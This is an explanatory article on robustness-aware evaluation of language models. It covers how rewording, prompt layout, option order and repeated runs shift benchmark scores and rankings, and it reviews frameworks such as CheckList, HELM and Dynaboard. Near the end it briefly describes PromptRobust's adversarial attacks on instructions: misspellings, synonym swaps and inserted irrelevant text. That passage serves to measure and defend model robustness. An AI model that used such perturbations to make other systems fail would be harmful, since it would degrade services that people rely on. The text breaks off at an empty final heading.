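# Robustness-aware evaluation of language models: how tests can report robustness alongside accuracy

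## What does it mean to report robustness alongside accuracy?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and buyers use benchmarks to compare models, and researchers use them to track progress. The result is usually a single figure, accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly. Robustness-aware evaluation repeats the test with changes that should not affect the answers, such as a rewording or a typing error, and reports both accuracy and a measure of how well the result held up.

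Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. The evaluator puts the item in a prompt, which is the full text given to the model. Most evaluators build their prompts with a prompt template, which is fixed text that surrounds every item. For arithmetic problems, the template might ask the model to show its steps and then give a single number on the last line. Software extracts that number and compares it with the answer key. If 150 of 200 numbers match, the accuracy is 75%.

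Someone chose every part of this procedure and could have chosen many parts differently. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluation bodies, covers the selection of items, the prompt format, the number of trials per item, the scoring method and the summary statistic. The wording of each question is also a choice. An author who wrote "A shop sells pens at three for £2. How much do 12 pens cost?" could have written "What would I pay for a dozen pens if three cost £2?" without changing the arithmetic. A published score is therefore one of the many scores that equally valid ways of asking would have produced.

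### Robustness and consistency

The two pen questions are variants of one item, meaning versions of it that ask for the same answer. The original also counts as a variant. A perturbation is a procedure for turning the original into a variant, such as paraphrasing the question or adding two typing errors. It is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. Typing "cots" for "cost" preserves the meaning of the pen question. Typing 15 for 12 does not, because it changes the correct answer from £8 to £10.

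Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance under perturbations that should not affect it. Official definitions are broader. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts an international standard under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and NIST includes uses that nobody anticipated when the system was built. NIST treats accuracy as a separate property and warns that the two can conflict.

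Consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same answer, right or wrong, across variants or repeated runs. Some definitions of robustness include it. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines robustness using the model's error on the original input, its error on the perturbed input and the distance between the two results. The perturbed error and the distance have adjustable weights, and the formula uses whichever perturbation makes the total largest. A model can do well on the distance and badly on both errors, which is a good reason to measure them separately. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) instead limits consistency to repeated runs under the same conditions and places rewording under robustness. It treats consistency and robustness as parts of reliability, together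 with predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do).

A model that multiplies 12 by £2 and answers £24 to every version of the pen question is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Real models come close to this. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested a range of models on paraphrased multiple-choice questions. On average, models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for 70% to 85% of questions, and those that hardly ever changed their answers often had low accuracy.

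Agents, which are language models that act over several steps through tools, show similar behaviour. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) looks at cases in which a model took almost the same actions each time it attempted a hard task. An approximate text match marked 52 of the 61 such pairs of model and task incorrect. This is partly due to how the tasks were selected, since a task counted as hard only if the models averaged under 40% on it. The stronger evidence is that three of the four models gave fewer correct answers on hard tasks where they behaved consistently than on those where they behaved erratically. A consistency figure therefore cannot replace an accuracy figure. A robustness figure cannot replace one either, because a model that scores 20% under every wording still counts as robust.

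### Run-to-run variation

A language model's outputs can differ even when the prompt stays the same. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one of them. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours more probable tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to remove chance.

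Even at temperature zero, a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order affects the sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. Much smaller discrepancies are enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the output can then change too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the company's demonstration, in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs.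 Once the calculations no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

How much variation between runs matters depends on the length of the test and how close the systems' scores are. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each model in an Arabic-centred family on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reasoning strategies, or procedures for leading a model through a problem, with 30 runs of each. The best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. A one-point variation doesn't matter when two systems are ten points apart, but it can decide which ranks higher when they are nearly level.

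### An invented example

Suppose two models, A and B, take a benchmark of ten questions, and the evaluator asks each question in four wordings, the first being the original. The results below are invented. A tick marks a correct answer.

| Question | A, original | A, wording 2 | A, wording 3 | A, wording 4 | B, original | B, wording 2 | B, wording 3 | B, wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
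| 1–4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5–6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 7 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| 8 | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| 9–10 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Accuracy** | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary benchmark report would contain only the two "original" columns, and B would lead by 80% to 70%. Across all four wordings, A leads by 70% (28 of 40 correct) to 60% (24 of 40). Both of B's scores are correct, but the 80% measures its accuracy on the published wording alone, and the 60% covers four reasonable wordings of each question.

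In *Brittlebench* (2026), researchers at Meta and two universities found that a single meaning-preserving perturbation also changed the relative order of real models in 63% of cases. However, B's 20-point fall in average accuracy is at the far end of the results reported in experiments. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and found that average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points. They conclude that accuracy on the original wording remains a sound proxy for comparing models overall. Results on individual questions varied much more. For some models, more than a fifth of questions received a different mark under the original wording than under the majority of wordings. The averages moved little because gains on some questions offset losses on others. B has only losses, which makes the table easier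 to follow but less typical.

The two models also fail in different ways. A misses questions 8 to 10 however they are phrased, so whoever deploys it can learn which kind of question to send to a person instead. B's success on questions 5 to 8 depends on the phrasing. The researchers at Princeton University similarly point out that, over repeated runs, an accuracy score cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time, and that only the first allows a targeted fix.

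B answers all eight questions correctly only under the original wording, which should make an evaluator suspicious. A model that had seen the published questions during training could produce that pattern, and NAAIMES warns that training on a benchmark's contents can raise scores above what a model would achieve on unseen material. Chance could also produce it. With one run per wording, nobody can tell whether B failed question 5 under wording 3 because of the wording or by chance.

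### Ordinary variation, attacks and new kinds of question

Robustness testing covers three kinds of change, which require different tests. Natural variation is the different ways ordinary users phrase the same request, including typos. A deliberate attack is an input designed to make the model fail. Distribution shift is a change to a different kind of material from what the model was trained on, such as legal questions for a model trained on news. Natural variation is the main subject here.

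The literature has no settled way of separating natural perturbations, distribution shift and adversarial attacks, so papers classify similar language errors differently. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) places typing errors under natural perturbations, along with shifts in the data, and contrasts both with attacks. An earlier survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), counts differences in grammar errors and dialect as distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues discuss everyday spelling mistakes under adversarial robustness, in the same chapter as toxic prompts and attacks. Readers who see a model described as "adversarially robust" therefore have to check what the testers did to the input.

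Adversarial tests and tests of natural variation support different conclusions. An attacker keeps searching until something works, so one failure in a thousand attempts may be serious, and the outcome depends on how hard the attacker tried. Under natural variation, the frequency of failure matters, because users do not choose their words to defeat the system. Paraphrase tests like those Faghih and colleagues ran therefore estimate how often an ordinary user would get a worse answer than the benchmark score suggests, but not what a determined attacker could do.

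Generalising to new questions is a separate problem, even when they resemble the old ones. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the larger population of similar questions. In the invented example, generalized accuracy concerns rows the table might have had beyond these ten, while robustness to wording concerns the columns. Testing forty wordings of the same ten questions would still provide evidence about only those ten.

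### What the evaluator has to decide

The purpose of the test comes first, because B's 80% is the right figure for some uses. A government laboratory that wants to know whether a model can perform a dangerous task at all should look for the prompt that works best. NAAIMES allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do, provided the scoring stays the same. It also tells evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of items and report results on another. If they picked the best of four wordings and reported its score on the same ten questions, B's score would partly reflect luck. For a company that runs a public help line, B's 60% is closer to what customers would experience, since they choose the words.

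The evaluator then has to choose the variants and check that they preserve the meaning. The evaluator must also decide whether to count the original wording in the average. Leaving it out lowers B's average from 60% to 53%. The grid of results then has to be reduced to one figure that can be reported beside accuracy. That figure could be the average, but for a user who needs the right answer under every wording, B scores only 40%. NAAIMES suggests using mean accuracy to assess typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

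Cost limits this kind of testing. The example took 80 outputs, while an ordinary test of two models would have taken 20. Running every wording five times, the number of runs the Princeton University researchers used for each task, would take 400. Paying for repeats also leaves less money for additional questions or wordings.

The scoring rule can also make results unstable by itself. If the software accepts "8" but rejects "eight pounds", a correct answer will look like an arithmetic error whenever the wording of the question leads the model to spell it out.

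## How much do scores and rankings change when only the wording changes?

Interest in robustness-aware evaluation grew out of experiments that measured how trivial changes to a test affected scores. The early experiments changed the layout of the prompt or the order of the answer options, and some models' scores moved by tens of points. Later experiments reworded the questions. Rewording usually lowers a model's accuracy by a few points, and researchers disagree about how often it changes the rankings.

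### Prompt layout and option order

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the layout of prompts but not the wording. A prompt laid out as "Passage: … Answer: …" has labels, a separator after each label and a gap between the two fields. They wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts by changing the separators, spacing, capital letters and list numbering. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and drew ten layouts at random for each. For every model they measured the spread, the difference between its accuracy under the best layout and under the worst. Their search tool, FormatSpread, reduces the number of tests needed by concentrating on the layouts that look best or worst so far.

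The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76. In one task, the model had to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the colons must have made the model favor wrong labels. The scoring only compared the probabilities the model gave to the valid labels, so badly formatted replies cannot explain the low score.

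A spread is the gap between the best and worst results, so it can only grow as the evaluator tries more layouts. Going from ten layouts to twenty would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Layout also affected which model scored higher. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same layout does not make the comparison fair.

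Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested how the rankings of 11 open models shift when MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, is altered. In one experiment they shuffled the answer options in three subjects, after editing options such as "all of the above" that depend on their position. Yi-6b fell from third place to ninth, and Llama2-13b-chat climbed four places. Other changes, such as replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols or scoring the options differently, moved models by up to eight places on the full benchmark.

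Much of this came from the models' bias toward particular answer positions or letters. Llama2-7b normally scored 42%, but it scored 66% when the researchers moved every correct answer to option A and 23% when they moved them all to D. Small changes to the template's wording had much less effect. Removing the name of the subject, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left the ranking almost unchanged. The study therefore provides strong evidence that the format of multiple-choice tests affects rankings, but only weak evidence that wording does.

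### Paraphrased questions

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues reworded almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, three science benchmarks (ARC-C, OpenBookQA and SciQ), RACE, which comes from English reading exams, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write five paraphrases of each question, and kept the wording and order of the answer options the same. The 34 models tested had to reply with the number of an option, without reasoning first. Their average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 87% down to 24%, which is about what guessing would score.

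To imitate the variety of real users, the researchers assembled 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, choosing one of the six wordings at random for each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on typical mixed versions, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. These counts don't show how large the losses were. A model's average score over thousands of questions barely varies from one mixed version to the next, so even a very small loss can put it among the 28.

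Accuracy fell moderately, by roughly five points. It averaged about 59% across all models and benchmarks with the original wording and 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, although these averages may cover slightly different sets of questions. The ranking of the models on each benchmark stayed close to the original. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models but overstate how well the models perform, and they call for "robustness-aware benchmarks" that include varied wordings.

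The study's weak point is that the researchers checked the paraphrases only indirectly. They showed that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, that the order of adding them made little difference, and that the first and fifth paraphrases were equally hard. These results suggest that the five paraphrases resemble one another, but they do not show that the paraphrases keep the original meaning, since a change in meaning would also produce new answers. The researchers left manual checks to future work. HellaSwag is a particular concern because its questions often break off in mid-sentence. The researchers instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment, so its paraphrase could supply the ending that the model under test was supposed to choose.

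Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more carefully. Two automatic filters compared each paraphrase with the original question. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The effect of rewording differed by subject. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower across all wordings than on the original. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, five of the 13 scored higher on average than on the original wording. In the Qwen 3 family, accuracy varied less with wording for larger models and for models that reasoned at length before answering, but neither size nor reasoning removed the effect.

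Measurements on newer commercial models are fewer and smaller. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing a stored fact into an unrelated conversation. It paraphrased 50 test cases. The failure rate on unrelated conversations went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. On a second test, of whether stored memories make the assistant too agreeable, GPT-5.2 stayed at 52%. The largest of these changes is four cases out of 50, too few to tell an effect of wording from chance.

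### Why studies disagree about rankings

Whether a ranking looks stable depends largely on how far apart the models' scores are and how the researchers count changes. Most of them use Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

In the invented example below, rewording lowers scores by the same number of points in both groups of models. The scores are far apart in one group and one point apart in the other.

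| Place on original wording | Points lost | Wide group, original | Wide group, reworded | Close group, original | Close group, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 85% | 80% | 82% | 77% |
| 2nd | 2 | 70% | 68% | 81% | 79% |
| 3rd | 6 | 55% | 49% | 80% | 74% |
| 4th | 1 | 40% | 39% | 79% | 78% |
| 5th | 3 | 25% | 22% | 78% | 75% |

The wide group keeps its order, so tau is 1. In the close group, the leader drops to third place and the model that was second now leads. Four of the ten pairs have swapped, so tau is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. Now suppose the close group forms the top of a leaderboard of 34 models and no model below it changes place. Only four of 561 pairs have swapped, so tau is 0.99, even though a different model ranks first.

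The published results fit this pattern. Lunardi and colleagues tested models whose scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark. With 34 models, a tau of 0.9 still allows 28 pairs to swap order. This is compatible with the 63% figure for changed rankings in *Brittlebench*, which uses a different measure where one swap between neighbours can count as much as a complete reshuffle.

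When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Yi-6b lost 8.3 points and fell to ninth place, because the models in third to eighth place were only about six points apart. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the rankings before and after shuffling agree, was 0.564. The paper describes this figure as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but it is actually on the ordinary scale, which runs from −1 to 1. The accuracies listed in the paper show that 12 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order, and (43 − 12) / 55 is 0.564. The rescaled figure would be 0.78, so readers who take the paper's description literally will think the ranking changed more than it did.

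Real models at the top of a benchmark often score as close together as those in the invented group. On GSM8K, the five best models that Faghih and colleagues tested scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the original wording. GPT-4.1-Mini scored highest, and GPT-4.1 tied with GPT-4o for the lowest of the five scores. When scores were averaged over all wordings, GPT-4.1 came first with 89.7%, a tenth of a point ahead of GPT-4.1-Mini. That gap is about one question in a thousand, which is too small to show that GPT-4.1 is the more robust model.

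Rankings this close also change when the wording stays the same. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a knowledge benchmark with 899 questions, tested this by repeatedly leaving out a random half of them. Among the top ten models, the average tau between the reduced and full rankings was 0.89. The benchmark's developers calculate that it cannot separate models less than about two points apart. A study that rewords questions and counts every swap will therefore include many swaps between models that the benchmark already could not tell apart.

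### Had the models seen the original wording?

Model B in the earlier invented example might have memorised the published questions. Real models could have done the same, since most of these benchmarks have been public for years. Memorisation would inflate their original scores, but they might still perform equally well across users' new phrasings.

Some models memorise benchmark questions, but the amount varies widely by model and benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) keep writing after answering a benchmark question, and counted how many other test questions each model reproduced in full, with the options and the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K, but only 7% of MMLU and none of HellaSwag. The other three reproduced no OpenBookQA questions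 and at most about 5% of GSM8K. Marking all reproduced questions wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. This adjustment is severe, since ERNIE could presumably have answered some of those questions without memorising them.

If memorised wording caused the losses, they should be larger on benchmarks that have been public for longer. *SPENCE* (2026) tests models that translate questions into database queries, using paraphrases ranked by how far their sentence structure departs from the original. Accuracy fell steadily with this distance on three older benchmarks but changed little on BIRD, a newer one. This is the best evidence for memorisation, although the benchmarks may differ in ways other than age. Lunardi and colleagues also tended to find more losses on older benchmarks, but with six benchmarks the trend was not statistically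 significant.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares subjects within MMLU. When the questions referred to things indirectly, six models lost seven points on average. They lost almost 20 points in law and ethics, where a separate scan had found many questions already online or in other text. This part of the study used only 100 questions across six subjects, and indirect references may just be harder to understand.

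Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, tested the explanation more directly. They obtained two new versions of each of 200 GSM8K questions and 200 ARC questions. For GSM8K, a script checked that each version kept all the numbers and the answer. They also wrote questions that had never been public, to see how much rewording alone would change the scores. Five open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, did between 2.5 points worse and 4.5 points better on the published wording, and none of the ten differences was distinguishable from zero. The test could have missed small effects, and the researchers could rule out an advantage for the published wording much above five points in only four of the ten cases.

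They then trained four small models on 100 of the published GSM8K questions to measure the effect of a known leak. Compared with questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. About three quarters of the gain therefore carried over to the paraphrases, although the uncertainty runs from half to all of it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) had already reported that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on the original benchmarks.

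A model trained on a benchmark can lose no accuracy when the questions are reworded if the answer options stay the same, so a paraphrase test can miss the leak. When Opoku and Banahene trained one model on ARC questions together with the text of the correct option, accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones. Lunardi and colleagues also kept the options unchanged, so their test would have missed this kind of memorisation.

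The same experiment makes memorised wording a poor explanation for losses across a whole benchmark. Deliberately leaking GSM8K questions produced a visible loss of only about six points on those questions. At that rate, a model would need to have memorised more than four fifths of the benchmark to lose five points on average. ERNIE's record on OpenBookQA shows that this is possible, but the other three base models had memorised far less. The calculation is rough because the visible loss varied between the four small models and was absent in one.

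Models also change their answers in ways that memorisation does not explain. A model that has memorised a question's wording should do better on that wording, but the models that Faghih and colleagues tested also improved on some questions when the wording changed. Models with no known exposure to HellaSwag also scored about 21 points lower on its paraphrases, according to a 2026 reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng that Opoku and Banahene cite.

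Faulty paraphrases may account for part of what remains. Two of the studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and got conflicting results. Faghih and colleagues measured 91.0% on the original wording and an average of 84.8% across wordings. Opoku and Banahene, after giving the model enough room to finish its answers, measured 93.0% on the original questions and 93.8% on the rewrites. Their script rejected any rewrite that changed a number, whereas Faghih and colleagues relied on language models to filter the paraphrases. If one paraphrase in twenty had altered the problem, that alone could have lowered the model's score by more than four points. When Faghih and colleagues scored each question by the majority result across its wordings, which a single bad paraphrase rarely changes, the loss shrank from 6.2 points to 2.2. Scoring errors could produce the same pattern.

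## What did the first robustness frameworks measure?

Researchers built robustness tests for language software before prompts became the usual way to use it. In 2020 most systems were classifiers, each trained for one task, such as labeling a review "positive" or "negative". These models took no instructions, so the early frameworks changed only the text for the model to label. Later frameworks applied the same tests to models that answer prompts.

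### Tests for particular weaknesses

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method based on the software engineering practice of testing what a program does without looking at its code. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the model's answer. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. The table gives examples from sentiment analysis, with failure rates for Google's commercial service in late 2019.

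| Test type | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 54.2% |
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet about flights | Same sentiment | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

Each rate covers many similar cases, which testers produced by filling slots in sentence templates or editing real tweets. The invariance and directional tests need no answer key because they only compare the model's outputs before and after the edit. This saves labeling work, but an invariance test measures only consistency.

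CheckList reports failure rates rather than an overall robustness score. Ribeiro and colleagues compared these rates with ordinary benchmark accuracy, and the two often did not match. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used research models, had exceeded human accuracy at deciding whether two Quora questions were duplicates. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in a question, BERT failed 18.2% of the tests and RoBERTa failed 12.0%.

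CheckList also helped people find bugs. Eighteen participants spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. Those who worked without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had its templates found 6.2, so most of the improvement came from knowing which abilities to test.

A test aimed at a weakness can make a model look far worse than it would on typical text, so a failure rate on templates does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of templated sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that benchmark accuracy can hide basic weaknesses.

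Invariance tests cannot detect a model that is too insensitive to its input. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* by making small edits that usually changed the correct answer. One item paired the question "Should uniforms be worn at school" with an argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions, and the correct label was "against". Changing "worn" to "banned" made the correct label "for". A model that ignores the edit and answers "against" both times gets the edited item wrong.

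Gardner and colleagues edited items from ten datasets. They reported each model's score on the original items, its score on the edited ones, and its "contrast consistency", the share of sets (an original item and its edits) in which the model got every item right. Repeating the same answer throughout a set counts only if it is correct each time. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, a leading model scored 79.9 on the original items and 54.2 on the edited ones, and its contrast consistency was 39.0%.

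The edited items might have been harder than the originals, so the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets. Their accuracy hardly changed on film reviews (94.3% to 93.9%), but their score fell 6.8 points on a reading test called Quoref. They did not take DROP, where some edits added a reasoning step. Extra difficulty can't explain the whole DROP result, though, because the model did worse on edits that reordered events (47.3) than on those that added steps (67.5).

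Experts have to write contrast sets. Most edits took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours, and the researchers argued that software could rarely write them unless it could already do the task. Later benchmarks could therefore use contrast sets only for datasets that already had them, whereas they could add typing errors to almost any dataset.

### From separate tests to a single ranking

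By 2021 a developer who wanted to run several kinds of robustness test had to combine separate tools. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) put four kinds in one toolkit: subgroups of a dataset (such as short reviews), edits such as typing errors, adversarial attacks, and additional datasets. The toolkit produced a "robustness report" that listed the model's results on each. The researchers wanted to make reporting routine, since only 6% of the 3,301 models they found on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in September 2020 had any evaluation results in their documentation.

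They tried the toolkit in a three-hour session with a member of the Salesforce team behind a commercial sentiment service. Performance fell by up to 18% on some topics, by 6% under typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public dataset. A text's topic may therefore have mattered more than its wording, but the comparison is uneven. The 18% is the worst result from 172 subgroups, enough that some will do badly by chance, while the 6% comes from only four kinds of edit.

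*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) combined robustness with other measures into a single number, the Dynascore, to rank models. Its platform ran every model on the same hardware and measured task performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. It defined robustness as the consistency of a model's predictions under typing errors and small paraphrases, and fairness as their consistency after swapping gendered words or names common in different ethnic groups.

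The Dynascore converts each measure into points of performance and takes a weighted average:

Dynascore = sum of (weight × measure ÷ exchange rate)

Performance has a weight of one half, and the other four measures have one eighth each. The platform converts each of those four into points of performance, using a rate calculated from the models on the leaderboard. For robustness, it sorts the models by performance, divides the robustness gap between each pair of neighbours by their performance gap, and averages the absolute values. The published sentiment scores give a rate of about 1.09, so one point of robustness counts as roughly 0.9 points of performance before weighting. By the same calculation, a point of fairness counts as about 1.9 points.

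A baseline can score 100 for both robustness and fairness by giving every text the most common label, because edits never change its answer. The table compares this baseline with FastText, a simple classifier, on sentiment analysis. The last column applies the formula to the published scores.

| Measure | Baseline | FastText | Effect on the Dynascore gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 35.93 | 53.32 | 8.7 points to FastText |
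| Robustness | 100 | 65.82 | 3.9 points to the baseline |
| Fairness | 100 | 78.52 | 5.0 points to the baseline |
| Speed and memory | slightly better | slightly worse | 0.3 points to the baseline |
| **Dynascore** | **57.94** | **57.39** | **about 0.5 points to the baseline** |

The baseline ranked higher even though it never used the text and scored 17 points lower on performance. Ma and colleagues had given performance half the weight to stop degenerate models from doing well, but in this case that was not enough. They let users set their own weights and warned against quoting a Dynascore out of context, because adding models to the leaderboard changes the exchange rates and therefore every model's score.

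### HELM and the worst-variant rule

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, kept Dynaboard's range of measures but reported them separately. Their benchmark, known as HELM, tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core datasets. Every model received the same prompts, which usually included five worked examples. The researchers used seven measures:

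- accuracy
- calibration, or how well the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often it is right
- robustness
- fairness
- bias, such as mentioning one gender more than another or linking groups with stereotypes
- toxicity, or abusive content in the model's text
- efficiency, including time and energy

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" reports results for 98 of the 112 combinations of dataset and measure. The two summarisation datasets have no robustness results because the researchers could not easily specify how the ideal summary should change when the source text does.

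To measure robustness, Liang and colleagues made mild edits to test items, of the kind that occur in real use, such as common misspellings and changes of capitalisation. They then scored each item by its worst variant. If a model answers a question correctly in its original form and with a misspelling, but gets it wrong in lower case, it scores 0 for that item. On a dataset with partial credit, an item whose variants score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets 0.4. The robustness figure is the average over all items. They measured fairness the same way, with edits such as rewriting the text in African American English.

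This rule removes the flaw in Dynaboard's measure. A baseline that always gives the same label gets no credit for repeating a wrong answer, so its robustness cannot exceed its accuracy.

HELM's best-known finding about robustness is that it correlated very strongly with accuracy on all the datasets. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on both. Liang and colleagues attributed the correlation partly to their measure of robustness, which is a model's accuracy after the edits and so depends heavily on its accuracy before them. If one model falls from 90% to 80% and another from 40% to 35%, the second has lost half as many points but still has a much lower robustness score. The researchers described typical losses of 5 to 10 points on question answering. On one question-answering dataset, TruthfulQA, the two most accurate models were more than 25 points apart, so losses of that size could not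 have changed their order.

Some models did lose far more than others of similar accuracy. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under the edits. The paper highlights this result in its introduction, but its discussion of question answering says that no highly accurate model had an especially large drop. Someone choosing a model for a particular task therefore can't rely on the strong overall correlation.

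On IMDb, a set of film reviews where the leading models scored close together, GPT-NeoX had the second-highest accuracy at 94.8%. Its robustness score was only 3.6 points lower, but that put it outside the top ten for robustness.

Liang and colleagues also used contrast sets for IMDb and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. GLM, the most accurate model on IMDb, lost 1.7 points under the mild edits and 8.7 when the edits changed the correct answer. The researchers warned that automatic edits may underestimate robustness problems. On BoolQ, GPT-J scored 55% on the original questions and 3.6% across the contrast sets. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything would produce this pattern, since it could get about half the original questions right but would fail whenever an edit reversed the answer.

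HELM's robustness score covers changes to the test item but not to the rest of the prompt, so it left out the largest effects of presentation that HELM found. In separate experiments, one change of prompt format cut the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model, from about 60% to 8.5% on a question-answering dataset. OPT, an open model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the researchers presented each possible ending in its own prompt, but 30.2% when they listed all the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam.

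### Attacks on the instructions

*PromptRobust* (2023), first called PromptBench, perturbs the instruction and leaves the test item unchanged. In a sentiment test, for example, it would edit the instruction "Classify this review" but not the review. It uses four kinds of attack: misspelling words, replacing words with near-synonyms, adding irrelevant text, and rephrasing the whole instruction. Its main metric is the performance drop rate, which is the drop in score as a share of the original score.

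The researchers concluded that the models of the time were not robust to these changes. Because their computing budget was limited, they tested only samples of each dataset and a selection of models. The name PromptBench was later used for a broader evaluation library, *PromptBench* (2023). Its results also show that every model tested was vulnerable, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 the most robust.

The edits are meant to resemble ordinary typing errors, synonyms and differences of style, but the researchers used attack methods to find them, so the results do not measure how much a typical user's wording would lower a model's score. Liang and colleagues had left attacks of this kind out of HELM because searching for the worst edit takes too many queries to each model. In later studies, Lunardi, Faghih and their colleagues also tested the effect of wording, but they used paraphrased questions and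 did not search for harmful edits.

### Limits of the early designs

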